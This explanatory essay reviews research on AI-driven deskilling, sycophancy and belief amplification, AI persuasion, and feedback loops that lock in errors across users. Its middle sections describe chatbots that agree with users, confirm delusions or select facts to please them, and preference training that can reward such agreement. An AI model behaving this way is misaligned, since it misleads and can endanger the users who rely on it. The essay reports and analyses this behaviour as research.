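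*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study at a German university, which surveyed students and staff three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people in the first survey to 22 of 23 in the last. People also became less confident that they could prove ChatGPT's solutions to harder problems were correct, but the study did not test their ability to check them.

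Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean lower skill. Someone who has just found a mistake in an AI's answer might be less confident because she now judges her own limits better. Some people also left the survey and others joined, and the share of students rose from 43% to 61%. With only 23 people in the last survey, one different answer moves a percentage by more than four points.

The same study suggests that people had reason to be less confident. On the hardest problem, finding the best solution under several constraints, fewer than half the answers were correct. Belief that the answer was right exceeded accuracy by about 35 points. However, only people who had used ChatGPT answered the question about belief, so the gap may partly reflect who answered.

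### Colonoscopies, exams and cockpits

Colonoscopy provides more direct evidence about checking, because doctors need the same skill to do the task alone and to notice what an AI has missed. The doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and an AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. If the AI fails to mark an adenoma, only a doctor who would have spotted it without help is likely to find it.

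*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after several medical centres introduced it. According to Trattner, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of about a fifth. If doctors really lost that much skill, that would seriously undermine the view that experts keep the skills that matter.

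But the study was observational, and other things may have changed when doctors started using the AI. Suppose that doctors always find adenomas in 70% of the patients who have them. If 41% of the earlier patients had adenomas but only 32% of the later ones did, the detection rate would fall from about 29% to 22% with no loss of skill. This could happen if doctors began to use the AI for higher-risk patients and examined mostly low-risk patients without it. Doctors could also have been busier in the later period.

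Even if detection really fell, doctors might have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and looked less carefully when there were none, rather than lost the ability to recognize an adenoma. Looking less carefully would still harm patients, but doctors might recover from it in days, whereas relearning what a flat or partly hidden growth looks like could take much longer.

School records cover a longer period and many more people. In *The generative AI learning penalty* (2026), Strömberg, Lei and Wu used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. By Trattner's summary, homework scores rose after students adopted AI, but closed-book exam scores fell, and students did worse on entrance exams in the longer run. One would expect this pattern if students handed in AI answers and practised less.

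The estimates depend on comparing students who adopted AI at different times. This assumes that, without AI, the scores of students who have adopted it would have changed in the same way as the scores of those who haven't yet. If students turn to AI because they have started to fall behind, their exam scores might have dropped anyway. AI would then raise their homework scores, while whatever made them fall behind would lower their exam scores.

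*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that avoids this problem. In the trial, by Barcaui (2025), undergraduates who studied with unrestricted access to ChatGPT did substantially worse on a test weeks later. Together with the Chinese data, this makes it more plausible that AI can reduce learning for more than a few hours. Neither result establishes deskilling, though. Also, knowing a subject helps people check an AI's answers, but it isn't the same as checking them.

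Pilots are closer to the people Bainbridge had in mind, because they learn to fly before automation takes over much of the work. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, found that flying skills fade when pilots seldom practise them. Trattner reports that this was especially true of cognitive skills, such as navigating and recalling procedures.

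This matters for AI assistants because checking an answer is also cognitive work. To tell whether a figure for empty flats is plausible, a person has to remember where the records are, what they count and how to calculate a share from them. If such knowledge fades faster than manual skill, people may get worse at judging whether a system is right while seeming as competent as ever at operating it. However, an autopilot handles a narrow set of tasks, which airlines can arrange for pilots to practise. Someone who uses an assistant for many kinds of work may find it harder to know which skills to practise, although she may keep using some of them elsewhere.

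### Why surveys can't show the direction

Surveys often find that people who use AI more report thinking less critically. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) report in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* that Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) found that heavier AI use went together with more offloading and lower critical thinking scores. They note that Gerlich's data are cross-sectional, meaning he compared different people at one time and did not follow the same people as their AI use changed.

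Such a pattern can appear even if AI changes nobody's thinking. Suppose 100 students like to work things out for themselves and another 100 don't. If 30 of the first group and 70 of the second use AI heavily, 70% of heavy users will be people who don't like to work things out, compared with 30% of light users. A researcher who surveyed these students only once could easily conclude that AI had made the heavy users lazy. Lack of time could also produce the pattern, since a student with an evening job has a reason both to use AI and to think less about her homework.

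Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted AI more used it more, and those who used it more reported less reflection, less need to understand the material and less critical thinking. The researchers suggest a "cognitive debt cycle", in which delegating work weakens students' ability to do it and makes them depend on AI even more.

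The researchers fitted a statistical model to their data, with arrows running from trust to use and from use to habits of thought. They chose the direction of the arrows before fitting the model. Its good fit shows that the answers are correlated roughly as they expected, but it does not test causation. A model in which students with weaker habits of thought choose to use AI more might fit the same answers just as well.

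One result from Choudhuri and colleagues weighs slightly against the idea of a growing debt. If AI use wore down students' habits over time, we might expect a stronger link between use and weak habits among students with more AI experience. Choudhuri and colleagues found no significant difference between more and less experienced students. They interpret this as a sign that experience doesn't protect students, which is possible, but it doesn't show that the harm accumulates.

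All the measures were self-reports. A student who notices how often she takes shortcuts may report less reflection than a classmate who takes just as many without noticing. Following students over time would help show the direction of any effect, but the researchers would still need to test how well the students reason.

### Skills and basic abilities

A 2026 review by four psychologists distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. People who claim that AI is making us less intelligent often treat the two as the same. According to PsyPost's *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading*, the review defines skills as things people learn through practice, such as flying an aeroplane or solving algebra problems. Basic cognitive abilities are the mental capacities that underlie many tasks, such as attention and working memory (holding information in mind while using it).

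The psychologists think skills can suffer from lack of practice, but they are more doubtful about harm to basic abilities. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that cognitive training mostly improves performance on the trained task, with no broad gains. Someone who practises remembering strings of digits, for example, may get very good at that without becoming better at following a complicated argument. If weeks of deliberate exercise barely change a basic ability, a few hours a day of AI use probably won't change it much either.

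This is a good reason to doubt the most alarming claims, but it doesn't disprove them. The evidence about training comes from attempts to raise an ability, and an ability that is hard to raise might still be possible to lower. A bad night's sleep, for example, makes it harder to concentrate, even though no exercise reliably makes people concentrate much better than usual. Most training studies also can't show what happens to children who have used AI since they learned to read.

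The distinction is less reassuring about checking, because much of checking depends on skills learned through practice, which are the vulnerable kind. Examples include reading a housing register, tracing a quotation and finding a fault in a computer program. A person could lose these skills and still have an excellent working memory. The losses could also be patchy. A lawyer who lets an AI summarize medical reports might become worse at checking those but remain very good at checking contracts.

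### Could the decline be irreversible?

A skill that fades may come back with practice, so evidence of deskilling doesn't show that the harm is permanent. Rani and colleagues note that studies of offloading in other fields have found that some skills recover after people stop using a tool, while some deficits persist.

Jolakoski and colleagues use a mathematical model to explore how a decline might become hard to reverse. The model tracks fluid intelligence, the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills people build through learning. How fast each one changes depends on the current levels of both. For example, people who reason well tend to learn more, so higher fluid intelligence helps crystallized intelligence grow. AI capability can strengthen or weaken these links, so the model can represent benefits as well as harm.

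In the model, under some assumptions, the two kinds of intelligence settle at a stable balance and return to it after a small disturbance. But if reasoning contributes less and less to knowledge, this balance can disappear. The effect is like slowly flattening a shallow dip that holds a ball on a hillside. The ball barely moves at first, then rolls away. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable balance point merges with an unstable one and both vanish. Under other assumptions, the two kinds of intelligence repeatedly rise and fall in a cycle.

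The model shows that a gradual change could have a sudden and lasting effect if people's abilities depended on one another in this way, but not that AI weakens the link between reasoning and knowledge or that people are near a point of sudden change. In the model, AI can also affect fluid intelligence, which is close to the basic abilities that Cash and colleagues think resist change. Jolakoski and colleagues state that irreversible decline caused by AI "remains a modeling hypothesis", and nobody has yet shown it in people.

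### A trial that could settle the matter

To find out whether AI causes a lasting loss of checking skill, researchers would need to start with people who already have the skill and randomly assign them to different ways of working for several months. Trattner proposes four groups for his trials. One gets the AI's verdict first, another judges the evidence before seeing the verdict, a third practises without AI, and a fourth does something unrelated. The last group would show how much skill people lose simply by not practising.

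Everyone would first take a test without AI help. It should include AI answers with planted errors, since a person might judge news headlines well and still miss a false step in a fluent explanation. The researchers would also need several equally hard sets of questions, and would have to vary which set each person got first. Otherwise, lower scores on a harder final set could be mistaken for deskilling.

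Trattner suggests a delay of one to two weeks before the later test, but says studies of repeated use at work or school need longer follow-ups. Researchers would also have to track people who drop out. If those who struggle most without AI don't return for the final test, the AI group will look better than it is.

If the AI group fell below both its own starting level and the group that did unrelated work, this would be strong evidence that AI use had caused deskilling beyond the effect of not practising. The researchers could then have everyone practise without AI for a few weeks and test them again. If the AI group quickly caught up, its loss would have been reversible. Otherwise, the researchers would have a reason to follow it for longer, though even a year without recovery wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent.

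A trial like this would be difficult to run in a hospital, because doctors can't withhold useful help from patients just to measure their own skill. Trattner recommends using simulations or past cases instead. Doctors could look for adenomas in recorded colonoscopies, for example, with the AI's marks switched off or some deliberately left out.

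## Can conversation with an AI strengthen a false belief?

An assistant's error that the user misses can come back later in the same conversation, as when the charity volunteer asks the assistant to explain its own 8% figure. The user can also introduce a mistake. If the assistant merely agrees with it, the user has no new evidence but may feel more certain and take the claim for granted in her next question.

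### Persuasion and manipulation

People consult advisers partly to revise their beliefs, so a change of belief doesn't by itself mean that anything has gone wrong. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons that bear on whether a claim is true and leaves her free to weigh them. Manipulation uses means that would work equally well if the claim were false, such as flattery, fear or a misleading choice of facts. Suppose a volunteer is estimating how many flats in her area are empty. An assistant that tells her where to find the register is persuading her rationally. If it describes only the three streets with the most empty flats, every sentence may be true, but her estimate will be too high.

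If developers train a chatbot to please users, it may support whatever a user already thinks. It can mislead someone in this way without favoring any particular conclusion.

### An echo counted as evidence

Suppose a tenant suspects that his landlord keeps flats empty to push up rents. He asks an AI assistant whether this is likely, and it agrees. Now more confident, he asks how long the landlord has been doing it, which invites the assistant to add details rather than question the story. Dohnány and colleagues call this process "bidirectional belief amplification". They argue that chatbots' tendencies and people's biases reinforce one another, and that in extreme cases this can bring on and prolong symptoms of psychiatric illness.

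The tenant starts 60% confident, or at odds of 1.5 to 1. He assumes that the assistant judges such questions independently and is right 80% of the time. Agreement would then be four times as likely if his suspicion were true as if it were false (80% against 20%), so by Bayes' rule each agreement should multiply his odds by four. After three agreements, each apparently based on new evidence, his odds are 96 to 1 and he is 99% confident.

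If an assistant agrees with everyone, its agreement is equally likely whether a user is right or wrong, so a user who was 60% confident in a belief should still be 60% confident. If the assistant instead echoes him 60% of the time and otherwise judges independently with 80% accuracy, it agrees 92% of the time when he is right and 68% of the time when he is wrong. Each agreement should then multiply his odds of being right by only about 1.35.

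| Agreements so far | Confidence if he treats each as independent | Justified if the AI echoes him 60% of the time | Justified if it always echoes him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| 2 | 96% | 73% | 60% |
| 3 | 99% | 79% | 60% |

Disagreement from an assistant that sometimes echoes the user would be much more informative than agreement. The assistant disagrees only when it judges independently, so a single disagreement should cut the user's confidence from 60% to 27%.

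### Can careful reasoners spiral?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated conversations like the tenant's. Their simulated user starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round, she voices one of them, choosing the false one 70% of the time if she is 70% confident in it. The chatbot sees two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. It then either reports one of these facts at random or says whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if that is made up. She then updates her confidence by Bayes' rule.

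The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident in the false claim. This almost never happened when she correctly believed the chatbot was impartial. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, and in half of conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that made up facts at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often, so the agreement itself caused some of the false confidence.

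Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything helped but did not solve the problem. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the two facts supports the false claim, so a truthful chatbot that picks facts to agree with her can usually find one. An impartial chatbot would give her a misleading fact only 40% of the time.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much. She formed false beliefs far less often, and a very sycophantic chatbot misled her less than a moderately sycophantic one because she noticed the pattern. But moderate sycophancy still raised her risk, and a chatbot that selectively presented true facts misled her more easily than one that made things up.

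The result for this informed user is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. If she starts undecided and understands how the chatbot might behave, probability theory implies that she can become 99% sure of the false claim in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. This limit doesn't apply to the user who trusts the chatbot completely. She follows Bayes' rule perfectly but, like the tenant, starts from a false assumption about her source. Real people probably fall somewhere between these two users.

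Suspicion doesn't always help real people, though. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who, after weeks of talking to a chatbot, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He began to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him but kept spiralling. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. They show that the problem is serious for some people, but not how common it is or how many of these people would have developed delusions anyway.

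### Learning an AI's bias

A feedback loop can also change how people judge things before they hear the AI's opinion. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition system trained on these answers chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

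The system exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a pattern is hard to learn, favouring the more common answer is an easy way to be right slightly more often. The researchers confirmed this by training the system on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad". It then called every array "more sad". When they instead trained it on accurate answers, with enough switched to create the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points.

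A new group of people judged each array, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Their first answer to each array, given before they saw the AI's, drifted towards its bias. They chose "more sad" 50% of the time before working with the AI, 51% in the first block of trials with it and 61% in the last.

Other groups did the same task with answers from people who had learned from the original 50 participants' answers. The researchers also told some groups that an AI's answers came from a person, or that people's answers came from an AI.

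| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the partner disagreed | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 61% |
| AI | Person | 17% | 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | 55% |
| People | People | 11% | No significant rise |

The drift occurred partly because the AI's answers were more biased and partly because people believed the answers came from an AI. This counts against treating a biased AI as just another bad adviser. However, people in this task had no way to find out the right answer, whereas the tenant could look for records of who owns the empty flats. The drift also never reached the AI's 65%. The bias would keep growing only if someone retrained the AI on the new answers, which the researchers did not do.

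The same kind of learning can improve people's judgment. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points increased their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Relative to where people started, the two algorithms had about equally large effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People who don't notice a biased system's influence have little reason to correct for it.

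Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. After seeing such pictures, people more often chose a white man when asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. The choices of people who saw abstract patterns instead did not change.

### Agreement in real conversations

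Sycophancy can affect how people see a quarrel as well as what they believe about facts. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 *Science* paper in which Cheng and colleagues reported that sycophantic answers are common across leading AI models. These answers can make people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it, while increasing their trust in the AI and dependence on it. This supports the claim that agreement can increase trust in an AI without making it more trustworthy. It is weaker evidence that sycophancy strengthens false beliefs, because someone who refuses to apologize may be in the right.

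In the largest study of ordinary use, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They found that about one in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information. About one in 2,100 contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

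In conversations with at least a moderate risk of this kind, the most common cause was Claude agreeing with the user. Claude rarely invented claims outright. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and in most cases the distortion grew as the conversation went on. The tenant's loop took a much more dangerous form in some conversations, where Claude treated technical glitches or chance meetings as proof that someone was persecuting the user.

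About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Part of the reason may be that users can test a program by running it but can't easily check a claim about what an absent partner is thinking. Potential distortion most often concerned other people's mental states.

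These rates are rough estimates. The main classifier's ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so many moderate cases could have been counted as severe. The classifier also had only the user's account, which wasn't enough to establish whether a partner really was abusive. On the other hand, it missed anyone who adopted a false belief but didn't say so in the same conversation. The study also did not compare the results with what users would have come to believe if they had asked a friend or searched the web instead.

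### How approval enters training

Developers often train an assistant by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They train a second system, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and then train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them and overlook errors, the next version of the assistant will tend to agree with users more.

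Whether this training rewards or discourages agreeing with a user's mistake can depend on how well raters check answers. Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that agrees with the user. They always choose the correct answer when they catch the error, but choose the wrong one 70% of the time when they miss it. If they catch 60% of errors, they choose the wrong answer in 28% of comparisons (40% × 70%), and training discourages it. If they catch only 20%, they choose it in 56%, and training rewards it. Weaker checking would therefore produce an AI that is harder to check, and the case for compounding requires this kind of amplification.

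Sharma and colleagues found part of this pattern in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Many of these users said they regretted it, which probably explains the low ratings. Users seem to rate harmful conversations highly unless they notice the harm.

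Training on such ratings could therefore make an assistant more sycophantic, but Sharma and colleagues found only limited evidence that Anthropic's training does. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into harmful deference or agreement, collected 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best. The answers it picked were about as likely to show such deference or agreement as answers picked at random. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favor honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset users' preference for agreement. Developers also now train assistants partly on written principles and model-made examples, so raters' mistakes are only one influence.

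The share of rated conversations with at least a moderate risk also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Each model may have been more agreeable than the last, or the kinds of conversations users rate may have changed. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, users may leave fewer ratings about mistakes and more about personal conversations.

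Developers may also face a trade-off between pleasantness and accuracy. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic.

### AI against expert persuaders

An assistant that argues for a position can change people's minds more than skilled humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed British policy questions by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, without knowing which it was. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that in people who had chatted about something else.

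| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | How much more the AI produced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them. Another eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the same AI, did not significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

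The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Groups of persuaders that made more claims were also more persuasive. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

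This makes it hard to classify such conversations as rational persuasion or manipulation. The AI gave people reasons, and they could have questioned any of them. But if people can't tell good reasons from bad ones, whether the reasons are true has little effect on what they believe.

The results modestly support the idea that people who know less are easier for an AI to persuade. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These leads don't show how much the AI alone moved each group, and people who know more about an issue aren't necessarily better able to check claims about it. Changing their minds also didn't necessarily make people wrong, since informed people disagree on these policy questions.

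AI also persuaded people to act. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, talking to the AI raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. But the effects faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A single conversation may therefore do little lasting harm or good. Daily conversations might renew the effect before it fades, but these experiments didn't test them.

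### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same persuasive power can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe to GPT-4 Turbo the theory and the evidence they found convincing. The AI answered with facts that addressed that evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who had rated their belief at 80 out of 100 would typically end at about 64.

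The effect lasted at least two months, and Costello and colleagues also saw it in people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered fell too. According to Scimex, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and the rest misleading.

*Science* has since published an expression of concern about the paper. The authors had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and size. The journal was still evaluating those results when it published the notice.

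*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extends the finding to another set of beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also co-wrote it, so it is not an independent replication. A separate group, Rani and colleagues, also found that a chatbot made people's judgments more accurate, but only on the news items they discussed with it.

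Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI has also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. This supports the view that an AI's design determines whether it strengthens or weakens false beliefs, since the effect depends on what developers or operators tell it to do. It's still unclear what happens when nobody tells the AI to persuade anyone. Costello's participants agreed to a conversation in which the AI would challenge them, but a user who asks an ordinary assistant to confirm his suspicion hasn't agreed to that, and he may leave if the assistant argues with him.

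### Which effect prevails in ordinary use?

Encouragingly, Luettgau and colleagues (2026, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues) found that conversational AI increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet did. But average knowledge could rise even if the AI strengthened false beliefs in people who came to it wanting agreement.

To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign volunteers a more agreeable assistant, a less agreeable one or only a search engine, and let them use it for several months on whatever they liked. Everyone would regularly report their confidence in a set of claims that the researchers had established as true or false. The set would have to include claims that users had raised themselves, because an assistant is most likely to echo users on those. The researchers could then compare how often each assistant strengthened a false belief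 with how often it weakened one, and check whether the changes lasted.

Such a trial would show typical effects, but rare, severe ones would be hard to detect. If 1,000 people each had 100 conversations, about 48 of the 100,000 conversations would show signs of a distorted belief at the rate Sharma and colleagues reported, and a few people might account for most of them. To study severe cases, researchers would need to use AI companies' records to follow consenting users across conversations.

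## Can errors become entrenched across many users?

An AI that echoes its user can strengthen a false belief within one conversation. If the developer also trains the AI on what users write, one person's opinion can reach thousands of others, and that person may later mistake their agreement for independent support. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that opposing evidence can hardly change, which they call lock-in. They offer a mathematical model, a simulation and a study of real messages to ChatGPT.

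### How confidence outgrows the evidence

In the model, *N* − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of flats in a town that are empty. In every round, each takes a new measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. Each holds a private belief, which is the average of their own measurements, and a combined belief, which also takes in the beliefs they receive from others. The AI receives every person's combined belief, and each person receives only the AI's.

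In this model, confidence can be counted in measurements, so a private belief has a confidence of *t* after *t* rounds. To form a combined belief, each party averages its private belief with the reports it receives, giving more weight to more confident reports. The AI may also discount people's reports by multiplying the confidence of each one by λ₁, and each person may discount the AI's report by multiplying its confidence by λ₂. With a multiplier of 1 there is no discount, and with 0.1, ten claimed measurements count as one.

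If *A* is the AI's confidence and *P* is each person's, then

*A*ₜ₊₁ = (*t* + 1) + (*N* − 1)λ₁*P*ₜ

*P*ₜ₊₁ = (*t* + 1) + λ₂*A*ₜ.

This would be the right way to combine independent reports. But the AI's report already includes what each person told it earlier, so people count their own measurements again without realizing it. Their inflated confidence then goes back to the AI, which passes it on to everyone. Putting the second equation into the first shows what happens over two rounds:

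*A*ₜ₊₂ = (*t* + 2) + (*N* − 1)λ₁(*t* + 1) + (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂*A*ₜ.

The first two terms are measurements and grow steadily. The last term is the AI's old confidence, passed to the people and back, and multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, old confidence shrinks each round, new measurements keep their influence, and everyone's combined belief approaches the truth. If the product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially, each new measurement counts for less than the last, and the shared belief settles close to where the first few rounds left it. Those rounds contained some random error, so the belief will not be exactly right.

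Qiu and colleagues print the theorem with the symbol for the private average, but it makes sense only if it concerns the combined belief, as the proof does. A private average uses only a person's own measurements, so it always approaches the truth as those measurements accumulate. One of the early update equations also mistakenly adds a person's own previous confidence instead of the other party's.

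### Three cases with 100 users

Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak. With 100 users, it holds whenever both weights are above 0.1. The table shows the results of the equations for weights below, at and above 0.1.

| AI's weight on each user, users' weight on the AI | (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ | AI's confidence after 10 rounds (1,010 measurements taken) | AI's confidence after 20 rounds (2,020 taken) | Combined belief |
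|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.1 | 0.5 | 87 | 206 | Approaches the truth |
| 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 280 | 1,110 | Approaches the truth, but becomes overconfident |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 4 | 12,206 | About 12.6 million | Freezes |

In the middle case, confidence grows with the square of time. By round 40, the AI is as confident as 4,420 measurements would justify, but everyone together has taken only 4,040. Doubling both weights makes the AI thousands of times more confident after 20 rounds than all the evidence could justify.

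However, the frozen belief can still be close to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the first three rounds permanently keep between 85% and 90% of the influence, but they include 300 measurements by users, and the random errors in those measurements mostly cancel out. The frozen belief is typically off by less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement. If one person's estimate of the share of empty flats is typically off by 2 percentage points, the town's frozen figure will typically be off by less than 0.2 percentage points, so it would not be 8% when the truth is 3%.

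An error that was in the AI from the start is more dangerous. If the AI begins with some confidence in 8%, a product above 1 multiplies that confidence along with everything else, so later measurements never outweigh it, as they eventually would if the product were below 1. The model therefore explains how a large error could persist better than it explains how one would arise.

It also shows why the timing of a correction might matter. Suppose the town council publishes a count and the AI gives it the weight of 10,000 measurements. When both weights are 0.2, a count published after 10 rounds moves the AI's belief about 45% of the way to the council's figure, but one published after 20 rounds moves it less than 0.1% of the way. That would support acting early, as people who think the risks compound recommend. But someone who saw the council's count would probably drop her old estimate instead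 of averaging the two.

### What could break the loop

In the model, nobody recognizes repetition. A user who knew that the AI had learned from people like her could give its agreement less weight, and developers might train AI systems to discount repetition too. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested such training in a simulated loop. In each of three rounds, a language model received an AI report and up to three human repetitions of it, none of which contained anything new. The more confident the language model was, the more repetitions it received. It then received one piece of real evidence. Models trained to discount derived reports drifted less during the repetition and responded better to the new evidence, with average improvements of 65% to 91% depending on the model and the measure. The experiment shows that double counting can be avoided, but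 it can't show whether people discount repetition, because the "human" repetitions followed a formula.

Trust may also fall as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. They note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the AI gives all users together the weight of one good source, for example, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product equals λ₂, however many users there are. Lock-in would then occur only if people gave the AI's report more weight than its stated confidence called for. Nobody has measured these weights for a real AI and its users, so we don't know which side of the threshold they fall on.

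The model allows trust to differ between users and change slowly, but the loop must stay above the threshold throughout. A public scandal about wrong answers could push it below the threshold. Qiu and colleagues also leave out fact-checking and whatever an AI learns from sources other than its users, and they say how these would interact with the loop is an open question. For example, an assistant that consults the housing register brings in evidence that no user supplied.

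Other models produce lock-in without double counting. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), an assistant that closely matches its user's values earns her trust and influence over her, then holds her to the preferences it learned from her past. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) uses game theory to describe people who keep relying on AI after the benefits have shrunk, because stopping has become too difficult. Recognizing repetition would not help them. For example, a charity that had stopped training its staff to read the register might know its assistant was unreliable but have no alternative.

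### Simulated users and real messages

Qiu and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop with language models. They gave 100 simulated people opinions from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline is good for young people, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring from the US Supreme Court. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that supposedly had expertise but took its views from the group. The researchers used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate both the people and the authority.

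Qiu and colleagues saw opinions converge on an extreme in each of eight runs, which had different topics and starting opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the most opposed stances at the two ends, the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg run, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

The instructions probably contributed to this. They described the authority as having expertise, barred the simulated people from answering that the issue was complex, and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. No new evidence arrived during the runs. Since one model played everybody, the group might also have drifted towards that model's default opinion even without a feedback loop. Runs in which the authority never saw the group's opinions would help separate these explanations. Because the topics were largely questions of value, the loss of variety in the simulation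 doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be, focusing on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

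The variety of these concepts fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest that users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, though they don't think this explains the whole difference. They also found that the trend bent downwards at all three of the website's switches to a new model version that they could study. Other measures of variety mostly agreed, but on one of them variety seemed to rise after the last switch. Among the heaviest users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, though only two of the results were statistically significant.

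Slow changes, such as users becoming more experienced, can't easily explain why a trend bends on the date of a model switch. But the bend could reflect anything else that changed with the new version. For example, the new model might decline more questions about religion, or write longer answers that keep people on one subject. Users' messages would then immediately become less varied, even if nobody had changed their mind and the developer had never trained the model on users' opinions. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred, and call for randomized experiments.

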